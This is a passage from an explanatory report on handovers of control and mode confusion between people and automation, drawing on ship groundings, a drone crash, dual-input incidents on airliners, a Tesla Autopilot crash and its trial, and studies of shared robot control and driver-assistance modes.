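Soule explains why nobody did so. The helmsman believed that the button would send control to aft steering. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the watch, skipped the step, mistakenly believing that the ship was already in backup manual. The captain had ordered that mode 45 minutes earlier, so the accidental transfer had presumably changed it. The crew was therefore wrong about the steering mode, what the button did, and which station had control.

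The crew's training had not prepared them well to transfer control. The ship's written procedures did not describe how to move control between stations, and sailors could qualify for the helm without showing that they could do it. The lee helmsman was on loan from another ship with a very different console. The officer responsible for training standards on the bridge equipment did not understand the transfer procedure either. The fourteen people on watch had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous 24.

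In its summary, the US Navy blamed the accident on confusion after mistakes with the controls, a failure to follow the rules of navigation, and watchstanders who did not know their equipment. The NTSB instead put the main blame on the Navy's oversight, which had left the crew with poor training and procedures, and listed backup manual mode as a contributing factor. It also found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the errors more likely.

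The NTSB's account is more useful for preventing a repeat. Better training would make slips on the touch screen rarer, but a slip could still transfer steering to another station. The NTSB recommended keeping these destroyers in computer-assisted modes except in emergencies, so that a second person has to act before control moves. It also recommended written procedures for transferring control and linking the throttles. In an emergency, the crew would still lack the two-person check and would need to know what the override button does.

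### HMNZS Manawanui: levers that the autopilot ignored

The bridge team of the New Zealand survey ship *Manawanui* left the steering with the autopilot, whereas on the *McCain* another station had it. On the evening of 5 October 2024, the *Manawanui* was mapping the seabed beside a reef off Upolu, Samoa. It had two azimuth thrusters, propeller units that swivel to steer the ship as well as drive it. The thruster controls on the bridge could turn the ship when it was "in hand", but not when it was in autopilot. The crew selected the mode with a separate autopilot button, and moving the thruster controls did not switch the autopilot off.

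The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the sequence from the ship's voyage data recorder:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns to 340 degrees, towards the reef, in hand |
| 18:13:08 | The bridge team engages the autopilot, on the Court's assessment |
| 18:14:47 | The officer of the watch orders a turn to starboard, but the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:57 | The officer reports "no steering to starboard" |
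| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters astern at 80% power, and soon at 100% |
| 18:17:59 | The ship strikes the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:34 | Somebody on the bridge suggests taking the ship out of "auto" |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengages the autopilot and regains full control of the propulsion |

The ship was doing about six knots before the attempted turn. According to the recorder, the thrusters kept pushing ahead after the officer ordered them astern to stop the ship, and the ship sped up as the officer asked for more power. The most likely explanation is that the orders for power got through and the orders for direction did not, so "full astern" drove the ship faster toward the reef. If so, the controls were still partly working, which is harder to recognise than a total loss of response.

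The ship travelled another 365 metres between first touching bottom and getting stuck, according to the Court's final report. gCaptain, reporting on the interim findings, gives 635 metres. Everyone on board got off. The ship caught fire, capsized and sank.

In the ten minutes after the grounding, the crew looked for a fault that did not exist. They selected backup control on both thrusters and got no response. An officer looked over the stern and saw nothing to explain the trouble, and a team found no damage in the thruster room. The bridge team had some reason to expect a breakdown, because a thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand a week earlier. The officer of the watch and the supervisor had also been discussing machinery breakdown drills about a minute before the controls stopped responding. The Court found no evidence that the ship had lost power or had a steering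 failure.

Even with the wrong diagnosis, the crew could have regained steering at once by following the bridge cards for a thruster failure, whose first step was to switch from autopilot to manual control. The thrusters' movement was also a clue to the mode. In autopilot the port unit stayed pointing fore and aft while the starboard one steered, and in manual control both moved. The Court later used this difference to work out the mode, but someone on the bridge would have had to know about it and look.

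The Court gave three direct causes: the heading towards land, the crew's loss of awareness that the autopilot was on, and the mistaken diagnosis followed by the failure to use the cards. It also listed twelve contributing factors, most of them organisational:

- Neither the captain nor the supervisor on the bridge held the required endorsement for this particular ship. The officer of the watch held one without having completed the courses for it.
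- The Navy had never formally approved the ship for survey work.
- The officer planning the survey was not qualified to do so, and nobody had loaded a navigation plan into the electronic chart system.
- The ship sailed with 20 reported personnel deficiencies against a crew of 45.
- The supervisor's role was poorly defined, and the supervisor did not understand the ship well enough to oversee the officer of the watch.

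In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), the Chief of Navy also said that differences between ships force sailors to learn new procedures each time they change ships. The *McCain*'s lee helmsman had faced the same difficulty.

The Court made recommendations on training, risk management, staffing and procedures, but did not recommend any change to the autopilot or the thruster controls. An alarm that sounded whenever someone moved the thruster controls in autopilot would have been cheap to add. With it, the officer would have known within seconds that the ship was still in autopilot, which the bridge team took almost thirteen minutes to find out.

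### Nogales: one lever with two meanings

On 25 April 2006, a US border patrol Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot moved control to a second console. Control went to the intended console, but a lever there was in the wrong position.

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew from one while an agent operated the camera from the other, and either console could fly the aircraft. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) sets out what a control called the condition lever did in each role:

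| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris wider |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. If the pilot's console froze, the checklist required the pilot to push the other console's lever forward before switching. That night the pilot's console froze. A failure to establish a link with it had already delayed take-off, according to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. The pilot was in a hurry and switched without using the checklist, leaving the lever in the middle (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007). When the second console took command, the lever's position caused it to cut off the fuel.

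The pilot saw the drone losing height but could not tell why. The second console's main display showed no engine data, because camera operators did not need it, and the system used the same tone for every kind of fault. As the engine stopped, the drone shut down electrical systems, including its satellite link. The pilot could not tell whether the second console had also frozen, and sent the drone onto the automatic route it flew when it lost contact. Without power, it sank too low for the ground station to reach and crashed within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was injured.

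The second console at Nogales was working, but the pilot suspected that it was not. The NTSB concluded that a pilot who had quickly recognised the engine failure should have been able to restart the engine. On the *McCain*, the helmsman's control was inactive, and the helmsman thought the ship was broken.

The accident shows why control positions must match before a transfer. A lever's position is a standing command, and a console that takes over starts obeying its own levers immediately, wherever the last user left them. Aft steering on the *McCain*, with its rudder order at 33 degrees left, had the same defect. Designers can deal with it in three ways:

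1. A checklist can tell the operator to match the positions. This costs nothing to build, but it depends on someone following it during a failure.
2. The system can refuse the transfer until the positions agree. After Nogales, designers proposed this for the Predator's ground station, though the NTSB could not yet judge whether it worked. The system would need to remember the frozen console's last valid commands in order to compare them.
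3. The system can hold the last command until the new operator deliberately changes it, which control engineers call a bumpless transfer. On the *McCain* this would have kept the few degrees of right rudder on and delayed the drift to the left, but the helmsman's wheel would still have been dead.

A system that refuses the transfer or holds the existing command is safer than a checklist alone. In July 2004, the engine of a similar Coast Guard drone had already stopped after its crew switched consoles in the same way, though that crew restarted it.

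### What the three cases share

In all three accidents, control changed hands without the receiver confirming it. The *McCain*'s lee helmsman did not know that the lee helm had the steering. An autopilot can alert an officer that it still controls the ship only if its designers build in such an alert. The Nogales pilot was both giving and receiving control, and nobody helped with the checklist, although procedures called for an avionics technician to act as copilot. Spoken exchanges of control and software that grants control for a limited time (covered in a later section) are both meant to supply the missing confirmation.

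Both stations cannot always confirm a transfer. The frozen console at Nogales could not have done so, and a ship's crew must be able to steer from aft if the bridge is out of action. Unilateral transfer therefore has to remain available for emergencies. The check is better placed at the receiving station, which should require deliberate acceptance and show what its controls are about to command.

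The person who has lost control needs a sign too. On both ships the crew could see that the vessel was not responding, but that could have meant a breakdown as easily as a transfer of control. A wheel that lit up, stiffened or displayed "lee helm has steering" would have shown which it was. Such signs matter most in the first moments. The *McCain* had about three minutes between the helmsman's report and the collision, and the *Manawanui* had just over three between the first order that had no effect and hitting the reef. That was ample time to ask who had control and press one button, but not enough to search a ship for a fault.

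## Two controllers at once and partial overrides

The helmsman's wheel on the *McCain* did nothing because another station had control of the steering. Two people can also get into trouble when both sets of controls work. Each sees the machine respond partly to their own inputs and partly to the other's, and may attribute the difference to turbulence or a fault. A similar problem arises when a person takes over part of a job and leaves the automation doing the rest.

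### Air France 447: sticks that do not move together

Each pilot of an Airbus A330 flies with a small sidestick. The two sticks have no mechanical link, so neither pilot can feel the other's inputs or easily see them. If both pilots move their sticks, the flight computers add the two commands, up to the limit of one stick's full deflection, and audible and visual warnings alert the crew. Either pilot can press a button to give their own stick priority and cut out the other.

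On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break. The co-pilot in the right seat said "I have the controls" and raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

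The final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, describes how control moved between the two pilots' sticks. About 90 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the right-seat pilot said they had no control of the plane at all. The left-seat pilot said "controls to the left", took priority and twice pushed the stick fully left. The right-seat pilot took priority back almost immediately, without saying so, and kept flying. About two minutes later, both pilots were moving their sticks at once, and the right-seat pilot told the other to go ahead and take the controls. The recordings stopped about 40 seconds later.

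The investigators could not explain why the right-seat pilot took priority back, but they treated it as a sign that the pilots' division of work had broken down. *The Verdict on Air France 447*, a pilot's commentary in Smithsonian Magazine, goes further and finds no point at which the co-pilots clearly understood who was flying. That overstates the confusion in the first 90 seconds, when the right-seat pilot had announced control and the other was giving advice.

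The confusion over the sticks did not cause the stall either, because the aircraft had already left its safe range of flight within the first minute. The left-seat pilot had noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The right-seat pilot agreed but didn't lower the nose enough. When the left-seat pilot took priority, that pilot made two sideways inputs to stop a roll. These would not have ended the stall even if the left-seat pilot had kept control.

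Misread modes probably did more harm. When the speed readings failed, the flight computers dropped the protection that normally prevents an Airbus from stalling. The left-seat pilot read this change aloud, but the BEA thinks the right-seat pilot may not have understood what it meant and may have dismissed the stall warning as impossible. The flight director's guidance bars also disappeared, then came back in a different mode that directed the pilots to climb at 1,400 feet per minute instead of holding their altitude. Neither pilot called out the change, and the right-seat pilot probably tried to follow the bars.

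### The Paris Boeing 777: columns that pull apart

A Boeing 777 has two conventional control columns that normally move together, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing. BEA's *Dual inputs* describes three cases showing that dual inputs can be a problem even on aircraft without separate sidesticks, contrary to what aviation specialists had long thought.

On 5 April 2022, an Air France 777 from New York was approaching Paris Charles de Gaulle in low cloud. The crew disconnected the autopilot at 1,670 feet, according to FlightGlobal, and the co-pilot flew by hand. The co-pilot was surprised by the aircraft's bank and abandoned the landing. BEA's *Other reports* puts that bank at about half a degree to the right, while BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France* gives 6 degrees at the time of the go-around. Investigators found no fault in the flight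 controls.

The co-pilot raised the nose so quickly that the captain, who had been monitoring, pushed the other way. Both pilots then worked the controls for 53 seconds. For 12 of those seconds they pushed and pulled against each other so hard that the columns disconnected. The columns are designed to do this so that one pilot can keep flying if the other's column jams. They disconnect when the opposing forces differ by about 23 kilograms, and on the 777 they reconnect when the forces ease. While they are apart, the flight computers set the elevator from the average of the two column positions, so equal and opposite inputs cancel out. The crew regained control and landed on another runway.

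The other two cases involved ATR 72 turboprops. Once disconnected, their control columns cannot be reconnected in flight, and each moves only the elevator on its own side. In 2014 a Virgin Australia Regional crew flew into a sudden change of wind while descending towards Sydney. The co-pilot pulled the nose up to slow down. The captain also took hold of the controls without saying so, and the co-pilot unknowingly pushed against the captain. The manoeuvre overloaded the aircraft, damaged its tail and injured a cabin crew member who was not wearing a seat belt. In 2022 an Air Tahiti captain announced taking control during a hard landing in gusty wind, but both pilots kept making inputs.

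In all three cases, the captain was the monitoring pilot and reacted instinctively to what seemed an immediate danger. Aircraft with conventional columns generally have no dual-input warning, so preventing these conflicts depends on pilots announcing that they are taking control. Even an announcement can fail, as it did with the Air Tahiti crew.

Air France searched its flight data for similar events and found 0.4 dual inputs per 1,000 flights on its 777s in 2022, compared with 0.44 on its Airbus fleet. The comparison is rough, because the 777 figure comes from a scan of flight data and the BEA describes the Airbus figure as reported occurrences. Most of the 777 events were brief corrections during take-off or landing, and five years of data contained no other case of the columns disconnecting. Even so, the figures give little reason to think that linked columns stop a second pilot from making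 inputs. Airlines overlooked the problem on the 777 because its crews get no warning that prompts them to file a report, as Airbus crews do.

### Key Largo: the driver sets the speed and the car steers

A partial override cancels one automatic function and leaves another running. The cruise control that Andre and Degani described had only one function to override. A Level 2 car automates at least speed and steering, so a driver can override the speed control with a pedal while the car keeps steering.

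George McGee crashed a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 after overriding the speed limit set by its Autopilot system. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the undisputed facts. McGee had turned on Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combined adaptive cruise control with automatic steering and limited itself to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. He pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. After six seconds of this, the car was designed to display a message saying that the cruise control would not brake. The message appeared 66 seconds before the crash, enough time to cover more than a mile at 62 miles per hour, and McGee got no other alert in that time.

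McGee then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car was approaching a T-junction with a stop sign. Its sensors detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, about 45 metres from the Tahoe at that speed. The car hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing near it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

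In terms of Lu and colleagues' switches, the driver's command was controlling speed, the machine's was controlling steering, and alpha was close to zero while McGee looked for the phone. Neither was deciding whether to brake for the junction, because the cruise control had left speed to the driver and the driver was not watching the road. The car's separate emergency braking system might have braked instead, but it did not activate. The parties dispute whether pressing the accelerator had disabled it, and the plaintiffs' own expert never concluded that it should have activated.

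It is harder to say whether McGee was confused about the mode or just distracted. McGee testified to knowing that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was the driver's job, so McGee had no false belief about the stop sign. But McGee also testified to thinking that a car on Autopilot would stop for a parked car. If so, McGee knew that Autopilot was on but was wrong about what it would still do while the driver pressed the accelerator.

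The message about braking was meant to prevent this mistake, but it appeared only once, silently, and not again as the car neared the junction. The brake and accelerator also have different effects in the Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan systems that US researchers compared in the survey described below. Pressing the brake switches off all automatic support until the driver turns it on again, while pressing the accelerator suspends support only until the driver releases the pedal.

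### What the jury decided

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and most of it to McGee. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技.

Tesla says the car had no design defect and the driver caused the crash, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business groups filed in support of Tesla's appeal, argues that the driver "overrode every safety feature" and was steering and accelerating, so no ordinary buyer would have expected the car to take control back.

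This does not fit the court's account of the agreed facts, in which Autopilot was still engaged to some degree and the car "continued to steer" while McGee pressed the accelerator. The brief has better support for its claims that McGee had chosen the speed and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

The plaintiffs' lawyer described the verdict as a finding of shared responsibility and blamed Tesla for misrepresenting what Autopilot could do. At trial the plaintiffs pointed to three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The block would have removed the split in control. Tesla's manual said automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on this road.

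The plaintiffs' experts conceded that such a block would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that McGee might have reached for the phone in any car. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But Tesla's records showed that the car had locked McGee out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months. McGee often got it back by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive.

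The trial judge upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, according to Electrek, and Tesla has appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) also argues that punitive damages make no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

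### Does the steering stay on when the driver steers?

Car makers disagree about what should happen when a driver turns the wheel a little without meaning to switch the automation off. A driver passing a wide lorry, for instance, may want to move over within the lane. In a cooperative system, the lane centring stays on while the driver does this. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) explains how four systems responded in tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers:

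| System | When the driver steers within the lane | How lane centring resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Stays on | Not needed |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Stays on | Not needed |
| GM Super Cruise | Switches off | By itself, once the driver has re-centred the car and stopped steering, sometimes after a delay |
| Tesla Autopilot | Switches off | The driver must turn it on again |

Switching off when the driver steers can prevent mode confusion only if drivers know that the system has switched off. Defenders of this design argue that it prevents confusion because it leaves the driver as the only one steering. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 car owners who regularly used one of these systems. They showed each owner a video of a driver moving gently from one side of the lane to the other, and asked how their own system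 would respond.

Most owners in all four groups said the system would stay on. Most Ford and Nissan owners were right and most Tesla and GM owners were wrong, although all the owners had passed a test of reading their car's display. Only a small minority in any group thought the system would switch off completely. A Tesla driver who expects the system to stay on could nudge the wheel to give a lorry room, then relax their grip, leaving nobody steering.

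The survey also found that, in response to videos of a pickup towing a trailer close to the lane line, owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep both hands off the wheel. When the trailer was weaving, they were 48% less likely. They were also 26% to 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side, depending on the scenario. On an empty road, the two groups hardly differed in whether they said they would have their hands on the wheel.

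The percentages sound large partly because few people in any group would go hands-free near a weaving trailer, from 3% for Nissan to 11% for GM. The survey also recorded stated intentions from people who had chosen their own cars, so it cannot show that the steering design caused the difference. The finding about beliefs is stronger because the researchers could compare each answer with how the system behaved. It is evidence against the claim that switching off makes control clear, at least without a much more noticeable signal.

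### Averaging two commands

Engineers who build robots for people to steer face the same choice between sharing and switching. A common form of sharing is to blend the commands:

u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_robot

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, u_human is the person's command, u_robot is the command the robot's software computes, and a is the software's share of control, from 0 to 1. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) describes the usual way to set a. The software estimates the person's goal from their joystick movement, which it treats as noisy evidence, and takes a larger share of control the more certain the estimate is.

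Suppose a person is driving a powered wheelchair at 1 metre per second towards a pillar 2 metres ahead. The chair will miss the pillar if it has moved at least half a metre to either side by the time it gets there. The person steers left at 0.4 metres per second, which would carry the chair 0.8 metres left in the two seconds available. The software steers right at 0.6 metres per second, which would carry it 1.2 metres right. Either plan is safe. With left as positive and a set at 0.4, the blended command is:

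u = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0.24 − 0.24 = 0

The chair goes straight into the pillar, although the person and the software were each steering around it. The chair hits the pillar for any value of *a* between 0.15 and 0.65, so a small adjustment to *a* does not help. Pushing the joystick twice as far to the left moves the chair only 0.48 metres in two seconds, and it still clips the pillar. The person sees the chair not following a clear instruction and cannot tell whether the joystick is faulty or the software is steering the other way.

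Averaging works when the two commands are close together, since a path between two nearby safe paths is usually safe. It fails when an obstacle lies between the two paths. The 777 averages the positions of its two control columns, which is the same rule with the weight *a* fixed at 0.5.

### When to blend and when to switch

Blending is meant to deliver help smoothly and reduce the person's work. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) argues that abrupt switching can disorient users. In the study, twenty people used a game controller to direct a robot arm as it picked items out of a container. The software estimated which item the person wanted from their joystick and eye movements, and took a larger share of control as its confidence in the estimate rose. Compared with two earlier methods, it cut the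 time to retrieve an item by at least 61% and human input by at least 60%. Participants also reported feeling in control.

Their method chooses the movement that best satisfies both the person's command and the software's estimate, rather than simply averaging two commands, and rules out any movement that would come too close to an obstacle. It would not steer the wheelchair into the pillar, though it might leave it stuck in front. But the formula has a related weakness, because it bases the software's share of control on how widely its estimates are spread across the possible items. If two of six items are equally likely and the other four are ruled out, the software gets about 61% of the control and pulls the arm towards a point midway between the two. The person's next glance or joystick movement would probably show which item they want, and a wrong reach into a container wastes only a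 few seconds. Both earlier methods were also forms of shared control, so the experiment does not show that blending works better than a system in which one party at a time clearly has control.

Banik and Hovakimyan argue for exclusive switching, in which only one party controls the system at any moment. They object that blending depends on guessing the person's goal correctly and choosing a good blending rule, and offers few guarantees if either goes wrong. Their model calculates when each party should take over. They apply it to a simulated vehicle following a path, so they have not yet shown that people find switching clearer.

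The aircraft cases give mixed evidence from real use. They show that it is dangerous for two people to act at once, but also that exclusive control helps only if both parties know who has it. The Airbus priority button already lets one pilot take exclusive control, yet on flight 447 that control changed hands twice within seconds without settling who was flying.

The choice between blending two commands and giving control to one party can depend on how far apart the commands are. Blending works when a driver wants the vehicle slightly to the left of where lane centring would put it, because both are following the same lane and a mistake is easy to correct. When the commands point to different sides of an obstacle, the system should stop averaging them, give control to one party and tell the other. Such disagreement is easy to detect. The 777 already mechanically separates its control columns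 at about 23 kilograms of opposing force, and a warning triggered at that moment would have told the Paris crew that they were making opposing inputs.

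## What drivers believe about the mode their car is in

In the IIHS survey, most Tesla and GM owners misjudged how their cars would respond to a nudge of the wheel, although all of them could read the display. Drivers have more to keep track of when one car offers several kinds of automation. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) reports that a single vehicle can now offer manual driving, adaptive cruise control, Level 2, hands-free Level 2, and Level 3.

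Level 2 and Level 3 feel alike, but the driver's duties differ. In hands-free Level 2, the driver may let go of the wheel, as at Level 3, but must still watch the road, as in ordinary Level 2. The car's movement gives almost no clue to which duties apply, so the driver has to rely on memory and the display.

### Two modes in one Ford

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system with two modes of its own. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how it works in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E:

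| | Hands-required mode | Hands-free mode |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Any type of road | Certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps |
| Driver's hands | On the wheel | Needed only to switch the mode on |
| How the car checks on the driver | Force on the steering wheel, and a camera that tracks the driver's gaze | The camera alone |
| Top speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |

A driver in hands-free mode who accelerates past 80 mph puts the car into hands-required mode. A driver who does this to pass a lorry means to change only the speed but also changes the mode, much as the Bangalore pilot did by dialling in a new altitude. The car keeps steering as before. The icon on the instrument panel changes, but the first warning to hold the wheel appears only after 15 seconds without force on it, and at 80 mph the car travels a third of a mile in that time.

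This indirect mode change is less dangerous than it sounds, because in both modes the driver has to watch the road and the camera triggers an alert after five seconds of looking away. The NTSB blamed distraction and over-reliance for the two fatal crashes in hands-free mode that it investigated, which the next section covers. Moving between Level 3 and Level 2 matters more, because it changes whether the driver has to watch the road.

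### Sixteen drivers on a Swedish highway

In September 2022, Kim and colleagues observed sixteen people using both levels in real traffic, during 45-minute drives in a modified Volvo XC90 on a city highway in Gothenburg. All sixteen commuted by car and regularly used adaptive cruise control. Level 2 was Volvo's own system. The car had no Level 3 system, so a researcher hidden in the back seat simulated one by driving the car, a method known as Wizard of Oz. Another researcher in the back controlled the messages on the driver's display. Before the drive, the test leader explained what each mode did and what the driver still had to do.

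Drivers could switch on Level 2 with a button at any time. They could use Level 3 only on certain stretches, for about eight minutes in each direction, and only after the car offered it. At the end of each stretch, the car asked the driver to take over and then switched to manual mode. Each driver used one display on the way out and another on the way back.

| What drivers did | Times observed | With display A | With display B | Number of drivers |
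|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 unintentionally | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Tried to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 16 | 3 | Unclear |
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Kim and colleagues report 19 attempts to switch on Level 3 outside its conditions, but give two conflicting figures for how many drivers made them. Some drivers had not understood that they needed to wait for the car to offer Level 3. The display did not explain why the button had no effect, so they kept pressing it.

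The three drivers who switched off Level 2 by accident had pressed the brake or held down the accelerator. They drove manually without knowing it until they noticed the change on the display some time later. They could not explain it, and did it again. "Disengaged. Something again," one of them said.

In nine of the eleven hands-off cases at Level 2, the driver let go of the wheel completely, and in the other two the driver's hands hovered beside it, as if to test the car. Holding the wheel at Level 3 is harmless and may only mean that the driver doesn't trust the system, but one driver who did it was still "trying to figure out the difference between the two different systems".

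### What the car goes back to

Three drivers lost track of which mode the car was in after their first takeover request. Two of them had been using Level 2 before Level 3 and expected the car to return to Level 2, but it switched to manual mode. A driver with this belief may wait for the car to steer round the next bend when it won't. None of the three showed the same confusion at later requests.

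By contrast, drivers in an earlier survey by Kim and colleagues (2024) leaned towards manual driving after a takeover from Level 3. Because no fallback will match what everyone expects, Kim and colleagues recommend using the same rule whatever mode came before, so that drivers can learn it.

Drivers do not always learn a consistent rule, however. *Level 2 hands-off* (2023) reports a driving simulator study that the engineering company fka ran for the German car industry association. After a takeover signal, the car always dropped from Level 2 to adaptive cruise control, which left the driver to steer while the car still controlled speed. After drivers had experienced this at least four times, only 7 of 20 in one group and 10 of 19 in another correctly answered that the signal did not cancel the cruise control. They answered by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, so guessing would have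 produced about as many right answers.

These drivers made the opposite mistake to those in Gothenburg, because they thought the car had given up more control than it had. In two of the simulated situations, the cruise control was holding a speed too high for the road ahead. Ten seconds after the signal, 5% to 28% of drivers still had it on, depending on the group and the situation. That does not prove that they had forgotten about it. fka suggests that some expected it to adjust to a new speed limit and others missed the sign.

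### How drivers notice a change

In a 2020 on-road study of Level 2 cars, summarised by Kim and colleagues, Wilson and colleagues found that drivers often learned from the car's speed that the automation had switched on or off. Some realised it was off only when the car failed to slow down as they expected. Airline crews in Woods and Sarter's research found out in much the same way, when the aircraft did something wrong. Drivers in Wilson's study failed to notice that they had disengaged the automation by accident, even though a sound accompanied the visual signal.

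Kim and colleagues saw accidental disengagements again in Gothenburg and, citing Wilson's result, doubted that adding a sound would have helped. Wilson's result is weak evidence against sounds in general, because a different sound might have worked better, but it does show that designers cannot assume drivers will notice a signal just because it is both visible and audible.

In 2018, Feldhütter and colleagues found that drivers lost track of the mode more often, and made more mode errors, when the car alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when it offered only Level 2. *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) reports that a 2019 simulator study by the same group found transitions to be a particular problem. The Gothenburg results fit this pattern, but they cannot show that adding Level 3 caused the errors, because every driver there had both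 levels. The 2018 comparison is more direct evidence of that effect.

### What a wrong action proves

Plum and Shi argue that researchers cannot infer a driver's beliefs directly from behaviour, because a driver who texts in Level 2 may be either distracted or confused about the mode. A driver with a false belief can also do the right thing by luck or because the display prompts it. Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures.

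In fka's simulator, drivers had their hands off the wheel for 15% to 19% of the time they were driving manually, when few can have thought the car was steering. fka attributes this to normal habit or sensor errors. The hands-off counts from Gothenburg are therefore weaker evidence of mode confusion. The strongest evidence from Gothenburg is what drivers said aloud at the time, such as the remarks of the three who did not know which mode the car was in after a takeover.

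In *Mind Over Matter*, a second paper on the same drives, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) trace many of the errors to ideas about automation that drivers brought with them. The researchers had designed display B to be more explicit than display A, yet drivers made errors with both. This is good evidence that a clearer display does not remove the errors, but it may reduce some of them. Drivers tried to switch on Level 3 at the wrong time 16 times with display A and three times with display B.

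Kim and colleagues attribute that gap to trial and error, because both displays gave the same information about when Level 3 was available. They attribute a smaller gap, four hands-off cases versus seven, to the displays, because display A had a large picture of a hand on the wheel and display B had only a small icon. A few persistent drivers could have produced either gap.

Sixteen people are also too few to show how common any of these errors is. Three drivers out of sixteen is 19%, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 46%. The Level 3 drives were artificial. A person was doing the driving, researchers sat in the car throughout, and drivers were told not to touch the brake or turn the wheel, which anyone in a real Level 3 car might do. All the drivers were new to the car, and some of the Gothenburg errors might fade with practice, since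 Wilson and colleagues found that accidental disengagements came early in their trials.

### Does letting go of the wheel add to the confusion?

When fka began its work, German rules did not allow drivers to let go of the wheel in Level 2. The industry association wanted to know, among other things, whether drivers who did so would lose track of their role. In the simulator experiment on mode confusion, fka gave 58 people one of three versions of Level 2. The first required hands on the wheel and had a separate cruise control mode. The second also had that mode but was hands-free. The third was hands-free and could only be on or off. Everyone read a manual, practised for 10 to 15 minutes, and then drove for about 45 minutes through five situations in which they had to intervene.

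The hands-free drivers had their hands off the wheel for 87% and 94% of the time in Level 2, compared with 17% in the hands-on group. Yet fka found no significant difference between the groups in how well they understood the system, where they looked or how soon they acted after a takeover signal. Nearly all drivers answered the questions about their own role correctly, and nobody crashed. fka concluded that hands-free driving does not increase mode confusion when drivers receive information beforehand.

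fka acknowledges that the manuals may have improved the results in its experiments, but in its survey of American users, most drivers either had not consulted the manual or did not know of any situation in which they should not use the system. The experiment also had only about twenty people in each group, so it would have missed a modest difference. The industry that paid for the experiment had an interest in the result.

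The experiment did not test a car like the Mach-E either, because each driver had only one kind of Level 2. fka's trial on German roads came closer, because some of its cars combined hands-on and hands-free modes. Some drivers let go of the wheel when the hands-free mode was not active. fka treats this as a sign of possible confusion and accepts that similar modes in one car may mislead some drivers.

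The German and Swedish results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Researchers briefed the drivers in both studies, so the briefing alone cannot explain the difference. But the drivers in fka's simulator never had a mode that allowed them to stop watching the road, so they had no Level 3 habits to carry into Level 2. Letting go of the wheel probably confuses drivers less than having two modes that feel the same but require different things.

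### Owners who do not know what their car has

Most owners get no briefing from a researcher, and some do not know which systems their cars have. A driver who does not know that a car has lane keeping cannot know whether it is on. If lane keeping moves the wheel, the driver might blame the wind or a fault, as the two ships' crews blamed their steering gear.

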